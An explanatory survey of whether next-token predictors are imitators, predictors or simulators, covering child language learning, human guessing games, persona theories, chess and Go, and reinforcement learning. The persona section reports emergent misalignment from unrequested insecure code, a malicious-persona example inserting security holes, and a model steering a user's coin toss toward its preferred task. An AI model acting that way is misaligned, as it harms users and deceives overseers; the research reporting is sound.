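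The models also have an advantage that isn't reflected in the word limits, because they usually go through the text several times. The challenge didn't restrict this until its third year, when the organisers set a maximum of ten passes. They had argued that people can also return to what they remember hearing. But ten exact passes repeat more than a person could recall, since nobody remembers a year of conversation word for word.

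Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained a separate model on speech from each of 20 English-speaking families, recorded by cameras that the children wore. GPT-2 trained on all the families' speech combined, about 2.8 million words and word pieces, scored 67 per cent on a grammar test with simple vocabulary. Models trained on one family averaged 55 per cent. On a test of everyday knowledge, such as whether an event is plausible, even the combined model did no better than guessing.

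Even the largest training set for a single-family model contained only about 725,000 tokens, little more than a month of the speech a child hears by Frank's estimate. The low scores of these models are therefore weak evidence of what a child could learn from a whole childhood in one home. The differences between families are more informative. A model's quality depended on more than the amount of speech, and features of conversation between children and adults were among its best predictors. The models also tended to be better at predicting the words that children learned earlier.

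### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a father points at a dog and says "Look at that!" His daughter sees the dog, his finger and his face. The transcript has only his three words, and none of them is "dog". If he then says "He's wagging his tail", she can connect "tail" with something moving in front of her. A text model can learn that "tail" often follows "wagging", and with enough text it can describe a tail accurately, but it needs many sentences to infer what the girl could see.

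Psychologists call this *shared attention*, because both people attend to the same thing and each can tell that the other does. Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, studies it by fitting babies and parents with eye trackers. In *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026), Yu describes a laboratory built like an apartment, where families go about everyday activities in view of nearly 30 cameras. The eye trackers record what each person looks at, so a researcher can check whether a child was looking at a cup when a parent named it.

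Eye contact may also help babies decide which words are worth learning, as suggested by a study of infants in the United Kingdom and Singapore reported in *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains* (Dolan, 2026). It may do this by bringing the baby's brain activity into step with the speaker's. If so, two sentences that are identical in a transcript might teach a baby different amounts, depending on where the speaker was looking.

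Researchers still disagree about how important speech addressed to the child is. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that it matters a great deal for children learning English, and that overheard speech has less effect. But they also cite a study of the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, whose children hear very little speech directed at them. Children can apparently learn a language with much less directed speech than English-speaking families usually provide.

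Adding pictures to the training data gives words something to refer to, which transcripts and the Princeton recordings of speech could not do. According to *Scientific American*, Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a simple model in 2024 to match words with images, using only 61 hours of video and sound from one child's head camera. But the child had chosen where to look and what to pick up, and the model could only learn from the results of those choices.

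Children also learn by trying to speak. A boy who says "wawa" may get a glass of water, a puzzled look or the question "Do you want water?" Each response depends on what he has just said. In this respect, learning to talk is closer to DAgger, in which an expert responds to situations the learner has reached, than to behavioural cloning. A parent supplies the right word less reliably than DAgger's expert, but can also respond by giving the boy something he wants, such as the water.

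Transcripts do include such exchanges, and Frank's training data kept the children's side of the conversation. A model trained on it learns to predict "wawa" as well as the mother's reply. But the mother was answering the boy, so the model can't learn from her reply whether its own attempt would have worked. The model also gets a kind of correction that no child receives. After every prediction, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next.

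A child who wants water has a reason to keep trying until someone understands. The log loss has no counterpart to this, so training gives "water" no more weight than any other word that is equally common and equally hard to predict. Some researchers are trying to bring this side of learning into models. BabyLM now has a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one, and Raviv and colleagues suggest building a model with a body that learns from the results of its own actions.

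## Is a next-token predictor an imitator, a simulator or something else?

People often call language models imitators because a model that predicts human text well can also write text that resembles it. Some researchers reject the word because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Others prefer "simulator" because one model can write as thousands of different people, and some compare the model to an author whose best-known character is a helpful assistant. These descriptions differ partly in whether they concern the training task, the network that results, or the text the network writes. They also lead to different predictions about how models behave, and researchers have begun to test some of these.

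### The writer multiplies and the predictor factors

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to calling next-token predictors imitators in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He used "GPT", the name of OpenAI's models, to mean any model that learns by next-token prediction. He was answering a common argument that a model trained to copy human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

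Yudkowsky imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer of that line only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model predicting "89" has read only "8633", so it must find the factors, which takes up to 24 divisions if it tries each prime in turn. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but factoring the product is so hard that much of the internet's encryption depends on that difficulty.

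On a line such as "8633, 89, 97", a model's log loss falls as it gets better at factoring, whether or not the writer could factor. If the smaller prime always comes first, a model that guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes has a loss of 3.04 nats on that prime, while one that can factor has a loss of almost zero. The task is hard because the product comes before its factors. If the line were "89, 97, 8633", the model would only need to multiply, as the writer did. Ordinary text often puts results first too. A news report may open with who won an election, and predicting that sentence takes far more knowledge than reporting the result.

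Writing a realistic list of one's own is much easier. A program could choose the primes before writing each line, or recite lines it had memorised, and a reader who checked the multiplication would find no errors. Yudkowsky is distinguishing a predictor, which has to work out what a particular writer wrote, from an imitator, which only has to produce something such a writer might have written.

The same contrast applies to mistakes. Suppose a pupil adds 47 and 38, forgets to carry the one and writes 75. A model has to infer from earlier sums that this pupil forgets to carry if it is to predict that answer with confidence. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can act out another person's errors without being prone to them herself.

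### From a hard task to an inhuman mind

Yudkowsky concludes that human ability sets no limit on the prediction task, that the task is harder than being a human, and that a network that solves it would therefore be unlikely to think as humans do. His example of the list of primes directly supports only the first claim. The lack of a human limit doesn't show how far any real model will get, and he did not expect GPTs to factor large numbers.

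One critic, replying to the post, accepts that the difficulty of text prediction isn't capped at the human level but rejects the comparison with being human. The critic argues that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will report, and that this task has no upper limit either. The critic's example is a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, which required a human brain to model the results of vast numbers of particle collisions. On this view, text prediction looks harder than being human only if we compare perfect prediction with ordinary human performance. Yudkowsky replied that the post meant only that the difficulty of the prediction task doesn't stop at the human level.

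Another reply is that the maximum difficulty of a task reveals little about those who attempt it. Its example is a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the message can still win a third of the games.

The inference from a hard task to inhuman thinking is weaker still. The critic argues that a network's limited data and computing power can push it towards human methods as well as away from them. Running the same faulty procedure may be the most efficient way to predict a systematic mistake, such as forgetting to carry a digit. Predicting someone's random slips would take far more resources than the gain in accuracy would justify.

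A further reply is to test how much a model relies on human methods. The model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or predict the words of a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the written-out reasoning leads to better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps people take. There is evidence of this for other kinds of problem. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites research arguing that some tasks with several steps cannot be learned from answers alone, but can be learned when the training examples include the reasoning for each step.

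### How well do people predict the next token?

Human ability does not limit how well language models can do at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people play a version of Shannon's guessing game that used tokens instead of letters, with random passages from the web. The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player.

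Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent. The format put people at some disadvantage, because tokens can split words in unfamiliar places. The gap between people and models narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. They couldn't tell whether this was because the splits had confused people or because the remaining text contained fewer rare names, which models predict better than people do.

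A person's best guess at the next token doesn't show how well they estimate the probabilities of other tokens, but nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second game in which 54 people compared two candidates at a time, one from the original text and one from a small version of GPT-2. Enough of these comparisons determine a probability. If a player thinks "sugar" is half as likely as "milk" and "no" a quarter as likely, and rules out everything else, then the player's probability for "milk" is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 per cent.

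People also did worse on this measure than the small GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. This result is less certain than the first because players could choose only among eleven levels of confidence, some found the scoring hard to understand, and the method heavily penalises overconfidence.

In 2022 people still wrote much more coherently than the models that beat them at next-token prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including those that differ only in details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* adds that the models may have won through wider general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be a poor planner.

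In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, two forum users, dxu and habryka, discuss whether a model would reach human-level intelligence internally before its writing matched people's. Habryka expects such a model to develop many abilities far beyond any person's, such as memorising facts and predicting tokens. The guessing game results support this for token prediction, though they don't show that the models were more intelligent than people in any broader sense.

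### One network, many characters

AI safety researchers once expected advanced AI to take one of three forms: an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is a *simulator* rather than any of these. Scott Alexander explained the idea on his blog Astral Codex Ten the following January. The laws of physics govern how a person behaves but don't have that person's goals. Similarly, a language model can continue a speech by Darth Vader without having Vader's aims. Janus calls characters such as Vader *simulacra*.

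On this view, the ability and goals in a text belong to the character, so a weak answer doesn't reveal the limit of what the network can do. Alexander describes a user who got a poor answer from a model, then a good one after asking how a super-smart AI would reply. The prompt that attributed answers to "Professor Smith" made models more truthful in much the same way.

On the simulator view, a purely predictive model also won't act to make its predictions come true. A person asked to predict the text of an old manuscript might phone the library that owns it. Alexander points out that GPT doesn't consider such steps, even if it could explain how to take them. It gets no practice at them in pretraining, because its outputs never affect which text comes next.

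The list of primes shows a weakness in the comparison with physics. Physics runs forwards from causes to effects. The writer also worked forwards, from the primes to their product, but the text gives the product first. A model that only repeated the writer's steps in order would therefore have no way to predict "89". "Simulator" is a good description of what happens when a model writes a story, but it doesn't explain how the network makes each prediction.

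Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give a related account of chatbots, concentrating on models with no training beyond pretraining. Such a model receives a hidden introduction that describes a helpful assistant, and it continues the dialogue as that character probably would. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre because it doesn't settle on one fully defined character in advance. At every point, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some out.

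Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot without hidden notes has nowhere to record a choice, so it only has to keep its answers consistent. Suppose it has said that the object is an animal, has four legs and lives in people's homes. If the player gives up, it may say the object was a cat. If the player regenerates that reply, it may say a dog, which fits the earlier answers equally well. A person who had chosen an object would name the same one each time. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid this problem by writing the object down in a private monologue, which today's reasoning models can do.

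Role play may also explain some false statements. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as the champions. On this account, it is playing someone who was well informed in 2018. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down" and that the underlying model has no beliefs or voice of its own.

### The assistant as a selected persona

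Companies now follow pretraining with *post-training* to produce an assistant, instead of relying on an introduction alone. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on conversations between a user and the assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that this training mostly selects and refines one of the characters, or *personas*, that the network learned to produce in pretraining. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the resulting persona as privileged, rather than one fleeting role among many.

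This account predicts how training on a narrow task will spread to other behaviour. For every example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer, and expect the assistant to become more like that character. Suppose a network gives a 99 per cent probability to a well-meaning assistant and 1 per cent to a malicious one. The well-meaning one would put a security hole in a program without being asked 0.1 per cent of the time, and the malicious one 50 per cent of the time. After one such program, Bayes' rule gives

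P(malicious | security hole) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.83

If the user had asked for an insecure program, perhaps for a lesson, both characters might supply it 90 per cent of the time. The program would then give no evidence of which character the assistant has, and the probability of malice would stay at 1 per cent.

Models trained to write insecure code that users didn't request sometimes also express a wish to harm people, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. If the models copied only the demonstrated actions, we would not expect either result, since the code is the same in both cases.

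In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many descriptions of Pangolin, an assistant that answers in German, but included no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Assistants also describe themselves in ways that make more sense for a human character than for a program. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. In a shorter statement of its theory, the *persona selection model*, Anthropic describes human-like behaviour as the default and says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way.

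Measurements of networks' internal activity provide further support. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a direction in this activity that separates the assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers can detect emotional content in internal activity as accurately in pretrained models as in models trained to follow instructions. Post-training had reorganised this information but not created it.

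These results don't show that the network is a neutral simulator of the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task, and cut the message off just before the result. Heads meant a puzzle about dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. A neutral predictor would give heads and tails about the same probability, but the model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its pretrained predecessor typically gave each result about 50 per cent. The missing word was part of the user's message, so the assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't its own.

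Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. The assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. Alternatively, the network may have preferences of its own and use the assistant only as a mask, a view that people often illustrate with an alien monster called a shoggoth. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism switches between characters. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics might learn to play someone who lies about them, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system would mislead users even though none of its characters lied.

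Two experiments on assigned roles suggest that both the character and the network affect behaviour. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell which of 43 assigned personas had produced a text. It was right 32.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent by chance, so the models did not write in a single voice. But the classifier relied on words and short strings of letters, so its accuracy may reflect what each persona talked about more than how it would behave.

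Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, placed models in scenes from books and scripts and compared each character's decision with what the model did without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model was usually more cautious than the character. An ideal simulator would play a reckless character recklessly, so this suggests a limit on role play. It doesn't show whether the caution comes from an agent behind the character or from habits left by training.

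The persona account is hard to refute because Marks and colleagues can attribute inhuman behaviour to poor acting. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself, which people rarely do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a coherent character and failed. They may be right, but because their account can explain both human-like and inhuman behaviour, they need to specify in advance which to expect. They acknowledge that their theory may be incomplete and could become less accurate as post-training grows.

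### A description of training or of thinking?

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that calling a language model a next-token predictor is no reason to deny that it thinks, because the phrase describes the process that shaped the model, not what happens inside it. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either, and a monk can choose celibacy.

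Alexander draws a closer parallel with *predictive coding*, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". Once the child has learned addition, they add the numbers without trying to predict the teacher. Alexander thinks language models can likewise learn methods for solving problems from training that rewards only prediction.

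Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts the end of a line in text of fixed width. The model has to count the characters already in the line and compare that count with the width. According to Alexander, the network represents these quantities as positions on spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Although the model is only predicting a token here, nobody could have worked out this mechanism from the phrase "next-token prediction".

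The phrase is slightly misleading about training as well. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a transformer can reuse computations from one token when predicting later ones. Training adjusts those earlier computations to improve the later predictions too. In a detective story, for example, a model may benefit from storing the fact that a character is left-handed, even if it doesn't help predict the next word.

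One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that people don't just predict their next words but also produce them, judge them before speaking and have motives for saying them. This is a real difference from pretraining, although reinforcement learning gives a model practice at producing answers and being judged on them. Another reader denied that language models have any internal model of objects. The comparison with evolution shows only that prediction could produce such a model, not that it has.

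The training task affects what a model learns. For example, networks learned a shortcut in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task. How a model was trained can therefore help explain where it fails, but "it only predicts the next token" is a poor argument that a model can't think.

### Where "imitator" fits

Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token, using the same loss as behavioural cloning, so "imitation learning" is an accurate technical name for the method. "Imitator" is misleading if it suggests that matching the writer's abilities is enough to get the best possible score. As the list of primes shows, a predictor can keep improving long after it has matched them.

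"Imitator" is the wrong word for the trained network because it doesn't describe how the network works. One part may follow a pupil's faulty method of addition, while another rotates curves to count characters. "Simulator" and "persona" are more informative because they imply something about what the network has learned, and the coin toss and the insecure-code experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

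The word "imitator" fits best when a program draws tokens from a pretrained model's probabilities. The resulting text imitates human writing, and does so more closely as the model's predictions improve. The word fits current assistants less well, because their developers have designed a character that no single author supplied and have used reinforcement learning to reward answers that work, whether or not anyone had written them before.

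## Can a machine trained by imitation outperform the people it copies?

A machine trained only to imitate can outperform everyone it copies if those people make different mistakes or know different things. It can't correct a mistake they all share, and imitation gives it no way to check an answer that nobody has written down. Reinforcement learning removes some of these limits because it rewards what works instead of what people usually do. The AI systems that settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics in 2026 come from developers who normally use both methods, and researchers disagree about how much imitation contributes.

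### Better than every player in the data

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to play chess by next-token prediction. It uses the word *transcendence* for a model that outperforms the best of the people who produced its training data. The data was about a billion games from the website Lichess, and each model learned only from players rated no higher than a cap of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. Lichess starts new players at 1,500, so the 1,000 cap left only weak players.

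Each model had 50 million parameters and read games as text, one character at a time. Its input did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To measure its strength, each model played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

The results depended on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model draws moves in proportion to their probabilities, and near zero it almost always plays the most probable one. At 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, though elsewhere the paper puts the 1,000 model nearer 1,450. In the similar Elo system, a player rated 450 points above their opponent can expect to win about 93 per cent of the points. The models did not outperform the players they were trained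 on at a temperature of 1, and the 1,500 model did not do so at any temperature.

### Why the most common move can be the best

Suppose five weak players often reach the same position. Each finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always makes the same blunder, a different one for each player. In their combined games, the best move appears 40 per cent of the time and each blunder 12 per cent. A model that copies these proportions finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, as the players do, while one that always plays the most common move finds it every time.

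A temperature T between 0 and 1 gives results in between. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the new values so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the best move's probability becomes 0.4² / (0.4² + 5 × 0.12²) = 0.69.

If four of the five players have the same favourite blunder, that blunder makes up 48 per cent of the moves, more than the best move does. A lower temperature then makes the model worse.

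| Temperature | Best move chosen, all blunders different | Best move chosen, four players share a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 32% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The common misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests are shared errors like this one, so a lower temperature doesn't remove them.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of the table's first row. If all the experts face the same situations equally often, a perfect copy sampled at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. They also prove that a copy of a single expert can beat that expert when sampled at a low temperature, if the expert's mistakes are random. A player who blunders at random on one move in ten gets through 40 moves without a blunder in only 1.5 per cent of games, while a model that always played this player's most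 common move in each position would never blunder.

In the real games, a low temperature helped mainly in certain positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits the idea that weak players usually choose reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

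It may also explain why the model limited to 1,500 did not improve on its teachers. In common positions, the players in its data chose less varied moves than those in the weaker groups. The researchers suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player who does the same. Players at 1,500 may all miss the same long plans, and a vote among them would not recover a plan that none of them sees. The researchers state that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

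### Copying the right person on each subject

Unlike chess players, who can't choose their positions, writers usually choose their subjects. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 50 per cent of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 70 per cent on an even mixture of questions. If each writes 80 per cent of the texts on their own subject, a model that copies their answers in proportion to how often they appear for each subject scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent, beating both experts even at a temperature of 1. If they wrote equally often about both subjects, the model would score 70 per cent, as they do.

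Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection*, and call the removal of unrelated errors *skill denoising*. They tested both by training a small language model, GPT-2, on paragraphs about an invented world. Simulated experts wrote the paragraphs, and each had some true and some false beliefs about facts such as who was born where. When 100 experts each knew 20 per cent of the facts and their errors were unrelated, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. In the selection experiments, each expert knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, and the model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

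A model may also combine facts known to different experts. For example, one expert may know which town a woman was born in and another may know who the town's mayor is, but neither can name the mayor of her birthplace. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill generalisation*, and it proved much harder. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut based on which names occur together. More varied wording in the training texts raised the model's accuracy to 37 per cent. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact, such as the town, raised accuracy to over 60 per cent, because one of the experts then knew each step.

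The paper does not cover what it calls *skill discovery*. In all its experiments, someone in the data knows each piece of the answer, and the model has to find the pieces or combine them. Finding something new also requires a way to tell good untried ideas from bad ones, which the frequency of an idea in human data can't provide.

### AlphaGo's rare move

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, started from imitation and improved on it by playing. A network first learned by behavioural cloning from 30 million positions in games between strong players, and predicted their moves correctly 57 per cent of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. The improved network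 beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible continuations, and the search worked better when the original imitating network proposed the moves to examine than when the network trained to find the single best move did. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people's choices cover a wider range of promising moves.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that, according to DeepMind, a human would have chosen about one time in 10,000, so a vote among human players would not have selected it. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

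A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and used no human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse.

Imitation was therefore unnecessary in Go, though the game is unusually well suited to learning from scratch. A computer can play millions of games, and even two players who move at random eventually produce a winner, so a program can learn from its first game. Theorem proving is harder to learn this way because a program that writes random symbols will almost never produce a valid proof to learn from.

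### Why a reward helps after prediction

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which prediction alone needs far too much data, but following it with a short period of reinforcement learning succeeds. The model reads 50 symbols, each +1 or −1, and must calculate their product, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even. Some training texts give only the answer, while others also show the running product after each symbol. For −1, −1 and +1, the running products are −1, +1 and +1.

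The working is easy to learn because each step requires one multiplication. The short texts are extremely hard to learn from because the model has to predict the answer in a single step, much as it had to find the factors in Yudkowsky's list of primes before reading them. In practice, the model learns to write out correct working in some answers and guesses in the others.

Suppose 25 of every 100 training texts show the working. If the model draws its answers at random from its probabilities, 25 answers in 100 are long and correct. Half of the 75 short guesses are also correct, so its accuracy is 62.5 per cent. But if it always picks the most probable token, it does no better than guessing. Once it has written a first symbol that matches the first symbol of the working, it could be starting one of the 25 long answers or have finished one of the 37.5 short guesses that consist of the same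 symbol. Stopping is therefore more probable than continuing, so it stops every time.

A low temperature improved the chess models because the best move was often the most common one, but it makes this model worse because most of the texts don't use the best method. At a low temperature, the model solves the task only if more than a third of the texts show the working, because continuing is then more probable than stopping.

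Reinforcement learning can raise the model above this threshold. In the simplest version, the model generates answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest with the usual next-token loss. Out of 100 answers, the program keeps all 25 long ones but, on average, only 37.5 of the 75 short ones, so the share of long answers rises from 25 to 40 per cent, which is above the one-third threshold. Each round doubles the odds of a long answer. If only one text in 1,000 showed the working, nine rounds would be enough to pass the threshold, provided that the model had learned the method from those rare examples.

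The experiments followed this pattern. When a quarter of the texts showed the working, a model trained by next-token prediction on millions of examples did no better than chance if it always chose the most probable token. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100 per cent with very few further examples, and its answers grew from one symbol to 50. This offers one explanation for the long chains of reasoning that current models write before they answer. Tsilivis and colleagues found similar behaviour in models that learned to multiply numbers, and in larger models on standard mathematics exercises.

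The analysis assumes that the training data already contains a few correct demonstrations, which the paper describes as a reasonable view of internet text, even for very hard tasks. The theory therefore explains how reinforcement learning makes a rare skill common, but not how a model could learn a method that appears nowhere in its data.

### A robot that practises

Robots can also start from demonstrations and improve through practice. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) describes SAILOR, a method that begins with an ordinary cloned policy that plans eight steps at a time from camera images. The robot then attempts the task, and SAILOR uses these attempts and the demonstrations to train two more networks. A *world model* predicts the result of an action, and a *reward model* scores how closely a situation resembles those in the expert's runs.

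Before acting, the robot takes the cloned policy's plan and tries many small changes to it inside the world model. It carries out the first step of the best-scoring version, looks again and makes a new plan. From time to time, the training program trains the cloned policy on the corrected actions, so the robot doesn't have to search for the same correction again. This is close to DAgger, with the search in place of the human expert.

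On twelve object-handling tasks, SAILOR outperformed policies cloned from the same demonstrations. The cloned policies still did worse when given five to ten times as many demonstrations. The robot needed no further human help because it could learn the consequences of its mistakes on its own.

SAILOR's reward still measures how closely the robot's behaviour resembles the expert's. It encourages the robot to recover after dropping an object and finish the task as the expert would, but it gives no extra reward for finding a better way. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, regardless of how people played.

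### Is imitation the wrong place to start?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI needs to learn mainly from its own experience. They expect human data to run short in fields such as mathematics and programming, and point out that it can't contain discoveries people have yet to make. A system trained to reason as people did several centuries ago would reproduce the mistaken physics of the time. To correct those mistakes, it would have to make predictions, act and observe the results. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable effects in the world, such as a student's exam results or a person's heart rate, rather than a human judge's opinion of an answer.

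Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. It has no goal in his sense, because predicting a token doesn't change anything in the world, and without a goal there is no standard for judging what is better to say. When Patel suggested that imitation provides useful knowledge to build on, Sutton replied that something can count as knowledge only if there is a way to find out whether it is true. He also thought that children learn mostly by trying things and only a little by imitation.

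The game with two rooms and one prize supports part of this argument, since only opening the door can correct the model's misplaced confidence. Sutton's remark about children fits the evidence less well. Babies experiment constantly, but 14-month-olds also copy an unusual action a week after seeing it once, and many human techniques are too long for each child to rediscover.

Patel replied that imitation and reinforcement learning work together. A model that has read human text already makes sensible attempts at a problem, and a reward can then strengthen the ones that succeed. In the task with 50 symbols, a model that wrote 50 random symbols would produce the correct working about once in a quadrillion attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward for it. After next-token prediction on texts, a quarter of which show the working, the model does so in one attempt out of four. Tsilivis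 and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could fail if it began before the model had learned the steps from next-token prediction.

Silver and Sutton's own example from mathematics combines imitation with trial and error. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of each method to use. Imitation greatly reduces the trial and error needed early in learning, but it can also limit what a system discovers. If a cloned player gives a strong move a probability of one in 10,000, it will rarely try the move and so may not learn how good it is. Where trial and error can start without help and the score is reliable, as in Go, the benefit of starting with imitation may eventually disappear. Most real-world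 tasks do not yet meet either condition.

### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using the ones it already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given a large number of attempts.

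A hypothetical set of 100 problems shows how this can happen. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves each of 80 problems in 1 per cent of attempts and never solves the other 20. Afterwards, it solves each of 60 of those 80 in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the original model should solve about one and the trained model 54. With 256 attempts, the original should solve about 74, because it has a 92 per cent chance of solving each of its 80, while the trained model solves only 60. Training has made the model far more useful but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

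Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original couldn't, however many attempts they allowed. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had been weakest. The two results could both be right, since short training may mostly sharpen existing skills while longer training adds to them.

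The dispute also depends on what counts as having an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in a trivial sense it could already write any proof. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model finds each one 5 per cent of the time. It would write the whole proof about once in ten trillion attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raises the figure to 60 per cent a step, the model will succeed about once in 165 attempts. Under these conditions, training can create a new practical ability by strengthening skills the model already had.

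### The mathematical results of 2026

A 2023 tool experiment by Yiu and colleagues supported their view that imitating human text is not enough for innovation. The mathematical results of 2026 refute the broader claim that AI systems built on human text can't discover anything new.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems across mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of them solve the problem completely and another 27 per cent settle special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from one AI agent working from a single prompt.

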